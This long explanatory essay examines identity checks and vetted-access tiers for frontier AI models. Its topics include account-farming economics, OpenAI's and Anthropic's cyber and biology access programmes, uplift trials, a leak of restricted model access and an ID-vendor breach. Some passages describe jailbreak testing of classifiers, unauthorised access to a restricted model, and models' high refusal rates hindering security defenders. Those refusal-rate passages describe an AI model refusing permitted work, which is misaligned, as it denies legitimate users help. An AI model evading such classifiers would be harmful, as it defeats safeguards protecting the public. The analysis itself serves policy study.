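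A passkey replaces the password with a secret key that stays on the user's phone or computer, or in a password manager. The service keeps a matching public key. At each sign-in, it sends a random challenge and checks that the secret key has signed it. Okta wants AI providers to require passkeys at sign-up, arguing that bots cannot produce them in bulk, and reports that it has not seen a passkey in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This evidence is limited because few services require a passkey to open an account, so abusers have had little reason to make them. Okta also sells the software it recommends, and it accepts that a passkey will not stop a determined person from creating one more account.

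### When farming trial credits pays

No check is perfect, so supporters judge a check by how much it adds to the cost of creating an account. Suppose a trial comes with credit worth C at list price. An account farmer uses a share s of the credit before the provider bans the account, and resells it at a fraction r of the list price. The account brings in s × r × C, so farming is profitable only if creating an account costs less than that.

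As of July 2026, Amazon gave new customers of its cloud service $100 in credit, which they could spend on AI models, including Anthropic's. Okta's investigators found an unauthorised reseller advertising that it pooled accounts holding such credit and charged its customers 5–15% of the official price. At those prices, each account would bring in $5 to $15 if the reseller used all the credit, or $2.50 to $7.50 if Amazon closed the account with half the credit spent. Amazon also offered a second $100 to customers who completed certain tasks, which would double these amounts.

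Researchers at Cambridge have measured one of the costs of an account, the price of a fake phone verification. Their paper *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks this price daily in 197 countries and for more than 500 online platforms. The seller of a verification receives the code that a platform sends by text message and passes it to the buyer. The average price over a year was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial." Even the Japanese price is just under the $5 that the reseller would earn from a fully spent account at its lowest rate.

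These prices are for one code. A finished account costs more, because the farmer may also need a card, an email address and a connection that does not look suspicious. Codes also often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The more reliable codes tend to come from physical SIM cards, which platforms find hard to tell from a normal customer's. If the buyer had to pay for failures, a 26-cent code that worked 21% of the time would cost $1.24 per success. That still leaves most of the $5 to $15 for everything else, so a phone check alone is very unlikely to protect a $100 credit.

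The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. This supports the case for identity checks, since it suggests that a single check by a phone company can raise the price of fake accounts on hundreds of platforms. But someone can often register an account in one country and use it in another. A provider that accepts British numbers at $0.10 gains little from Japan's strict rules unless it gives smaller trials in countries with cheap numbers, which would penalise honest users there.

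A provider has other ways to make farming unprofitable. It can ban accounts sooner, which lowers s, or release the credit in small portions so that it loses less before a ban. It can also offer a smaller credit. With a $5 credit, the same reseller would earn at most 25 to 75 cents per account, and an American phone code alone would cost more than the low end of that range.

Cursor did not at first require a payment card for its free trials. Witt recalled that computing for the trials came to cost about as much as computing for some groups of paying customers, or more. The company began to require a card and saw little drop in the share of people who went on to pay. It later ended the trials, leaving a free plan that covers a few minutes of use.

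The formula describes a reseller, who has to compete on price, and applies much less well to people who want the answers for themselves. A competitor copying a model, or someone trying to get past its safeguards, may value the use at the full list price or above, so for them r is 1 or more and a $100 credit is worth at least $100. The 100 accounts that defeat a 50-attempt quota cost $26 at 26 cents each, and would cost $1,500 if better checks raised the price to $15. That would put off most spammers and hobbyists, but a company or government with a serious purpose could easily afford it.

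### How common fraudulent sign-ups are

Most of the public figures come from Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies and sells a fraud detector called Radar. In Stripe's most striking case, a single user opened more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company and never made a legitimate payment.

Stripe has given different estimates of how often people open several accounts to abuse an offer. Sands said they make up about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies. In the Cursor talk, Bakouch said that 14% of new accounts were suspected of it. A month later, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (2026), Bakouch put the figure at more than one in six. Stripe also advertises that one in six registrations come from bad actors it already knows, but that is a different measure, because some of them may be known for using stolen cards rather than for opening several accounts.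 Stripe has not explained the differences, which could reflect different months, different companies, or whether the abuse was suspected or confirmed. Even the lowest estimate, about one sign-up in 14, means the problem is common, but no single figure here is reliable enough to base a budget on.

The growth figures also vary. Lin and Wang reported that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Sands described a fourfold rise over six months, and Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* quoted Stripe as saying that trial abuse had more than doubled in that time. Better detection may account for part of any increase, because Stripe was improving its models during the same period.

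Sands described an AI company whose trials cost $25 each in computing. Only 4% led to a paid subscription, so the company spent $625 on trials for every customer it gained. Stripe concluded that the great majority of those who did not pay had never intended to. Lin and Wang estimated that Radar saved four AI businesses $4.4 million in two months by blocking 550,000 risky trials, or about $8 a trial. A reseller who could get 5–15% of that $8 would take in between 40 cents and $1.20 per trial. A phone code and a card check might well be enough to make farming such trials unprofitable, but they are not enough for a $100 credit.

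Fraud detection has its own errors. Stripe reports that its detector has a precision of 95%, meaning that 95 of every 100 trials it flags are fraudulent. It flags about 155,000 trials a day, so if businesses blocked all of them, they would turn away about 7,750 honest people daily. Precision also doesn't measure how much fraud the detector misses, and Stripe has to decide for itself which trials were fraudulent, often by guessing what someone intended. Stripe counts 42% fewer fraudulent trials at businesses that use Radar, so many still get through or move elsewhere.

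### Checks on people and businesses

Requiring government ID makes extra accounts harder to get than requiring a phone code does, because each one needs another person, or at least another convincing document and face. It also makes bans harder to evade, since a banned user can buy a new phone number for a few cents but cannot easily pass as someone else.

OpenAI introduced an identity check for its API in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that an organisation needed a government ID from a supported country to use the company's more advanced models, and that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets a stricter limit of one account or organisation per person, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. The person needs a physical ID and may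 have to take a selfie.

OpenAI may also ask a business for its registered address, its tax or registration number, and proof that the applicant can act on its behalf, and can compare these with official records. Staff cannot override the result, which prevents fraudsters from persuading them to do so but leaves an honest applicant with few options if the software is wrong. People who fail keep the access they already had. The check therefore mainly protects extra features, and most users of OpenAI's ordinary tools never have to complete it.

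Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that a new privacy policy, in force since 8 July, covers these checks for free accounts and the paid Pro and Max plans. Anthropic also checks businesses, asking for their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as during an appeal, and has said it does not copy the images or train models on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users were still worried about what would happen to their data.

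An ID check is made only once, so it shows who opened the account but not who is using it six months later, after the owner has lent, sold or lost the password. A business check similarly does not cover the people who use the company's app. ID checks therefore work best when the provider also watches for sudden changes in how an account is used.

### What the law requires

China requires providers of software that generates text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card. The requirement is part of its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023. Chinese phone companies register numbers to named people, so a phone check there is stronger evidence of identity than in Britain or the United States.

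American law has concentrated on developers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and how to contact the company, according to the National Law Review. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* found the same core requirement in the New York and Illinois measures. A developer could meet these duties without asking any user for ID. However, it must follow the plan it publishes, so a company that includes identity checks in its plan may no longer be free to drop them quietly.

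Proposals to identify users first applied to customers of companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government make these companies verify their clients, as banks do, partly to close gaps in export controls. The scheme was aimed mainly at those who might be training a powerful model, a much smaller group than chatbot users. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that such a rule could also cover AI companies' APIs, though VOVE ID sells identity checks and would gain from a broad reading.

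Laws to protect children are pushing chatbot companies to check users' ages. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* cites the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243 as reasons these companies need a reliable way to tell adults from minors. A company can sometimes do that without learning anyone's name, for example by estimating age from how a person writes, but that kind of check would not stop an adult from opening 100 accounts.

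## The case for giving the strongest capabilities only to vetted users

A provider can use an identity check to decide who gets an account and how the model behaves for each user. The model could fully answer a vetted user's question about hacking or biology but refuse the same question from an unvetted user.

The argument rests on dual-use requests, which a defender and an attacker would word the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". An engineer might ask this to repair a program, and a thief who has stolen the program might ask it to break in. A filter that checks only the wording must allow both requests or refuse both. OpenAI admitted that such restrictions had hindered people working in good faith. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders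 were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working demonstration of a software weakness, and 20 of them are attackers. If the provider refuses everyone, 980 defenders go without help. If its vetting turns away nine in ten attackers and one in five defenders, it helps 784 defenders and two attackers. That may be a good trade-off if the worst an attacker can do with the answer is break into one badly maintained website, but it is a terrible one if a single attacker could start an epidemic. Vetting in biology therefore needs much stricter checks and far fewer approved users.

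Supporters also want defenders to have the strongest tools first. OpenAI expected in February that many providers would soon offer models that are good at hacking, some with open weights, so attackers would eventually get similar help. Early access gives defenders time to repair their software before then. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Installing the update protects users from attacks through those vulnerabilities, whichever model the attacker has.

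Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general rule that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. They would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited models for learning, require registration for research and development, and reserve models at or near the frontier for vetted organisations and purposes. A developer could not move a powerful system into a more open tier by calling it educational. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers. This is much stricter than current practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best general models to the public and hold back only certain abilities.

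### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check were refused less often during security work, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing weaknesses in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Even approved users were not allowed to use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

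On 14 April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and add further tiers. Users at the top would get GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work and to analyse software without its source code, which helps investigators work out what a suspicious program does. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes OpenAI's aim to use objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and to automate decisions over time instead of choosing by hand who may defend themselves. OpenAI warned that customers who had zero data retention or came through another company's platform might face limits, because it would know less about what they were doing.

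GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed on 7 May, for a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT‑5.5, since the company had mainly trained it to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the versions handle one published weakness. The ordinary model declined to write a demonstration attack and offered ways to detect the weakness instead. With trusted access, GPT‑5.5 wrote the demonstration for a test environment but declined to run it against a live address. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber agreed to do both.

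An identity check cannot solve the problem raised by the last step in that comparison, because a verified engineer may still use the model against someone else's system. OpenAI acknowledged that, to widen access further, it would need more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

In August OpenAI released GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and reorganised access under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported how often each version completed sensitive requests in OpenAI's own test.

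| Access | Who can get it | What it is meant for | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT‑5.6 Sol | Any user | General work, with filters on security requests | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Finding weaknesses, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking repairs | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber with Daybreak Red | Defenders with separate approval | Advanced research, authorised security tests and confirming that a weakness is exploitable | 95% |

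Blue removes the separate filters, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse nearly all of these requests, so almost all the extra freedom on the test comes with Red. Because the test focused on advanced and partly offensive work, the half-point difference between the first two rows is a poor guide to how much Blue helps someone who reviews code or analyses malware.

Applicants for individual access must pass a government ID check and further identity checks by Persona, which also handles Anthropic's ID checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says OpenAI considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. According to it-daily, a German technology site, both Daybreak tiers also involve continuous monitoring and a legally binding agreement.

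OpenAI has tightened security for approved accounts in two steps. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on extra account security that resists phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a login. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system had similar protection. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a passkey stored on a hardware device, which makes the passkey very hard to copy. Members without one keep their ChatGPT account but return to ordinary access.

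OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT‑6 Astra, two days after that deadline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced security abilities. The public could therefore use Astra for other work, but most members of the trusted programme did not get its full abilities, despite their ID checks and hardware keys.

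### One Anthropic model with two levels of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to verify thousands of people, and quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI later restricted Astra's strongest abilities to an even smaller group.

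Nine weeks after announcing the preview, Anthropic publicly released a model of similar strength. It sold the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Fable has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Some of these classifiers don't apply to Mythos users.

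Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that harmless requests sometimes triggered them. Biologists will have encountered them far more often than that, because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. It made the safeguards this broad so it could release Fable sooner, and promised to narrow them.

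Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers gets much the same abilities as Anthropic's approved users. Anthropic therefore invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests. These testers found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they use one at scale. OpenAI has an extra barrier because it trains its most permissive model separately. If an attacker switched off GPT‑5.6 Sol's filters, the model would still refuse most of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, as it does for Blue users.

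Anthropic has also separated its permissions by field. In June it planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards still in place, while its security partners had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A virologist has no professional need for help breaking into computers, so keeping the cybersecurity safeguards in place limits the damage if someone steals the account. OpenAI also divides access by field, with a separate approval for GPT‑Rosalind, its life-sciences model.

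The biology programme also shows why Anthropic did not simply remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, which would have taken it away from people developing treatments too. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, and nine of the 14 targets in one study yielded strong candidates for new drugs. In another test, the model was better than specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

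By November 2026, when Anthropic announced version 5.2 of both models, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Anthropic had previously limited access to a list of chosen partners, so this change brought its approach closer to OpenAI's.

### How much models help beginners

Vetting burdens honest users, so its supporters need evidence that models make dangerous work easier. Researchers call the improvement over what people can do without a model "uplift". High scores on written tests do not establish uplift. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A beginner might still be unable to use the model's advice in a laboratory.

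*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could contribute than what an ordinary customer would have got.

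Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With only nine successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even if they did not finish.

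The participants' accounts help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes on a task that required exact sequences and materials. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

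In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift is well outside the pooled range for the models of mid-2025. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about those models, but it cannot rule out a smaller increase in risk, and models have improved a great deal since.

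Beginners gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models had their usual safeguards, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also be used for harm.

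This study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one condition, and a few found some of the test questions online. But the results probably differ more because of the kind of work involved. A model can supply most of the answer to a written problem, and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. In a laboratory, the novice still has to handle the equipment.

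Earlier trials also had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several from 2024 and 2025 that found no significant uplift, including one with 30 experts and a laboratory study with only eight people. Another found a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but reported no statistical test. Small trials can easily miss a real effect, so the trials that found no significant uplift do not show that the models were harmless.

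Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI's usefulness for hacking for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They gave AI to half of their 157 participants and compared how many in each half completed each of three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the estimated effects of AI were generally not statistically significant.

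The safeguards were on during that trial and hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much help people could get from ordinary public models, and probably understated how much the same models could have provided without safeguards.

Some of the same researchers repeated the challenges with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although their instructions contained no real security knowledge. Both models were public, and Anthropic has noted that Opus 4.6 lacks the classifiers that block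 cybersecurity requests to Fable.

That retest was not a randomised trial, and nobody was defending the target systems, as the researchers pointed out. But it comes close to overturning the earlier result, because a person who can install the tool no longer needs the skills that most participants lacked. It also counts partly against vetting as a remedy, because the agents that solved the challenges were already on general sale, and a stricter tier for later models would not take that ability away from anyone.

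*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, this one with 40 people who test security for a living or have experience of doing so. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI assistant. Everyone had eight hours to examine an identical network. The testers with AI made more valid findings and reached more of the network, although the best individual score went to someone without it. The researchers had chosen a Chinese model, DeepSeek‑V4.1‑Flash, partly because its safeguards rarely interrupted authorised work. Working alone, the same model failed to get into any of the internal machines, so skilled people still contributed a good deal.

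This trial supports the claim that defenders benefit from permissive tools. It also suggests that AI may help skilled attackers, since they do much the same work as security testers. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its strict biology safeguards. It worries about well-resourced people pursuing dangerous research, whom the trials with beginners did not study. None of these trials tested a model as strong as Mythos or Astra. The strongest evidence for restricting those two models comes from their developers' own capability tests, but their effect on real attackers is still a matter of judgement.

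### Leaked access, shared accounts and slow approval

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that people outside the approved organisations had been using it since the first day. They belonged to a small private chat group, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, the group combined this person's access with information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, and that its source said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity.

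Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, the company said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that access had spread beyond that supplier. It did not deny that outsiders had used the model, though it had not confirmed every detail of Bloomberg's account.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people probably had access through the 40 organisations. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of leaking or losing control of it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 4% with 40 people and about 86% with 2,000. Vetting an organisation therefore gives limited protection if the organisation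 then gives access to hundreds of staff and contractors.

Lindner went further and took the leak as a sign that China already had the model. He offered no direct evidence, and a chat group getting access with an insider's help does not prove that China did too. A leaked login is also less serious than leaked weights, because the provider can cut it off. But the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic had gone two weeks without cutting it off. The group's apparently harmless use may have made the group harder to notice, since a classifier for attacks would have had little to flag.

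Hardware passkeys make it much harder for a criminal to take over an approved account with a stolen password, but they can't stop the owner from lending someone the key or passing on the model's answers. Monitoring the account for changes in use won't help much if the borrower does similar work. Binding agreements may discourage people with a career to lose from sharing, at least if they expect the provider to find out.

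Stricter checks also take longer. When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, it expected reviewing and verifying users to take time, and did not yet offer GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to US government agencies. Delay matters most to a defender in the middle of an attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use frontier models while responding to a break-in. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix this, but it can help only companies approved before an attack begins. A hospital or small firm that has never heard of the programme would have to apply during the emergency.

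Approved users can also do harm by accident. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, testers with AI strayed much more often onto machines they had no permission to examine, even though a person supervised each session. An ID check would not have prevented this. Goller recommended isolating AI agents inside a company's own network and limiting which systems they can reach, so that a mistaken instruction or a wrong guess by the model cannot take them outside the authorised test.

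## The case against tighter access

Isolating AI agents inside a company's network limits the damage they can do, whoever is using the model. Some critics of tighter access want many more defences of this kind and less effort spent deciding who may use which models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond training models to behave well and keeping them out of the wrong hands.

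Suppose 100 attackers want a model's help, and each would succeed with it. Vetting that turns away 90 of them leaves ten successful attacks if none of the 90 finds help elsewhere, but 55 if half of them find equally good help. Defences that stop half of all attacks, whichever model the attacker used, would then leave 50 successful attacks without vetting and 27 or 28 with it. Vetting and such defences therefore work well together, and the value of vetting depends heavily on how many rejected attackers turn to other models, including open-weight ones.

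Kapoor and colleagues accept some limits. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses" and agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Resilience works better against some dangers than others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, as Mozilla could with its Firefox patches, but a vaccine against an engineered virus would take much longer to develop and distribute.

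Other critics object to the checks themselves. They include civil-liberties writers, security researchers and users who do not want to show ID. Developers of open-weight models have a commercial reason to agree with them, since people who leave a hosted service may become their users.

### Private rules for a general-purpose tool

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. OpenAI's leaders have also compared it to electricity. The paper uses the comparison to argue against treating AI as a separate species, but the comparison also helps to explain the worry about gatekeeping. An AI company, unlike an electricity company, asks what its customers will do with its product, and it can refuse them.

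Some of Anthropic's rules concern politics. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on 8 October that took effect on 12 November. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that political campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting, and that journalism was no longer listed as a high-risk use. Both changes may be sensible, but legislatures and election regulators normally decide how campaigns may target voters, and here a private company banned a practice and then relaxed the ban.

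Companies can answer that they publish their rules. Anthropic summarised the changes to its policy, gave users five weeks' notice, and said it revises the policy each year in response to its models' abilities and customers' feedback. Kembery and colleagues want companies to also publish their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it or not releasing a model. A rejected applicant could then at least check whether the company had followed its own rules.

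Published rules still bind the user more than the company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company limit or end someone's access if it suspects a violation. The user can appeal, but the company decides the appeal. Customer feedback also leaves out the people the company has turned away.

Competition gives users some protection, because a user refused by one provider can try another. It protects them less when one company has a clear lead. For example, a small security firm that Anthropic left out of its Mythos preview had to compete with larger companies that were included.

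Governments could take over decisions about access, as Shevlane suggested. Kembery and colleagues think governments need to get involved, because responsible decisions may conflict with a company's duties to its shareholders. But they also warn that centralising these decisions could lead to abuse of regulatory power. A civil-liberties critic might think it worse for a government to decide who may use AI than for several companies to decide separately.

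### The records an ID check leaves behind

In September 2026 IDScan.net, an American company that checks identity documents, admitted that intruders had got into its systems. According to Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, a criminal service had been selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The company gave state authorities a much lower estimate of at least 13 to 15 million stolen licences, which may change as its investigation continues, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*.

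The sellers used Krebs's licence as a free sample. It included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show security features the eye can't see. Experts warned that forgers could use such images to make licences that pass automated checks. So a breach at one company could weaken ID checks at others, including AI providers that use them to keep abusers out.

People whose documents were stolen may also struggle to find out about the theft. IDScan posted a notice on its website on 4 September, but the page included an instruction for search engines not to list it, according to Smalley (2026) in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*.

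IDScan's customers are businesses such as entertainment venues, car rental companies and cannabis shops, so the breach is only indirect evidence about AI companies. But in November, members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan and four other companies with questions about data security. One was Persona, which checks IDs for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter does not show that Persona did anything wrong. A post in the privacy forum thread *Anthropic to Require Identity Verification for Certain Capabilities on Claude* (2026) says that the chat service Discord dropped Persona after a user backlash and a reported data exposure in February, but a forum post is weak evidence.

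Craig Keefner, an analyst who tracks ID-checking companies, blames the industry's habit of archiving scans when a business needs only a yes or no. IDScan kept every record by default, and customers on its cheapest plan could not change that. Keefner's group found that ten of the 26 companies it looked at published nothing about how long they keep images of IDs. He told Krebs that American lawmakers had concentrated on requiring checks and done little to make companies delete what they collect.

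Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) argues that age verification "always ends up as identity verification". Anthropic's critics raised a similar worry that month, when many first noticed that Claude was for adults only. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) collected reactions from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One subscriber wrote that if Anthropic asked for ID, "I’ll simply cancel and use an open model." Another pointed out that Anthropic could not work out their name and address from their conversations, but would know both if it required ID.

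The restriction predates the argument about it. Gizmodo reported in June that Anthropic had announced in December 2025 it would flag users who seemed to be under 18 and deactivate their accounts. The comments are also poor evidence of how many people ID checks drive away. The first writer barely used Claude any more, and programmers can switch to an open-weight model more easily than most people. But those with the most to lose, such as an employee asking how to report a crime at work, are unlikely to explain on a public forum why they stopped using a chatbot.

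According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company requested ID only from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that this let them appeal instead of losing the account. That is better than a ban without an appeal, but a user whom Anthropic has flagged by mistake has to hand over a passport or driving licence to correct the error. Anthropic's own help page, however, does not limit the check to flagged accounts.

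### Proving one fact without handing over an ID

A provider often needs to know only one thing about a user, such as whether they are over 18 or already have an account. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach* (McConvey, 2026) presented the IDScan theft as an argument for digital credentials that protect privacy.

Anthropic already uses a simple version for age. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that a user whom Anthropic suspects of being under 18 can verify their age through Yoti, an outside company. They can take a selfie from which software estimates their age, photograph an ID, or share an "over 18" result from Yoti's app. Yoti deletes the images and personal data as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic learns only whether the user passed. Users have to trust Yoti to do this, but records stolen from such a system should contain far less than those stolen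 from IDScan. Anthropic's identity check is less private because Persona keeps the ID and selfie.

A digital credential can remove the need to send a document each time:

1. An issuer, such as a licensing office, checks a person's documents once and puts a digitally signed record on their phone.
2. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone sends the statement "over 18" with a mathematical proof that it comes from a record the issuer signed.
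3. The website checks the proof against the issuer's public key. In the most private designs, which use zero-knowledge proofs, it learns nothing else about the person, and the issuer does not learn which website asked.

To limit each adult to one account, a provider needs proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account there. An issuer gives each person one credential containing a secret number. The person's phone combines this number with the website's name to calculate a pseudonym, and proves the calculation is correct without revealing the number. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at one website, so the provider can recognise a second account or a banned user. Another website sees a different pseudonym, so the two websites cannot use the pseudonyms to match their records.

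| Check | What the AI provider learns | Does it stop a banned user from returning? |
|---|---|---|
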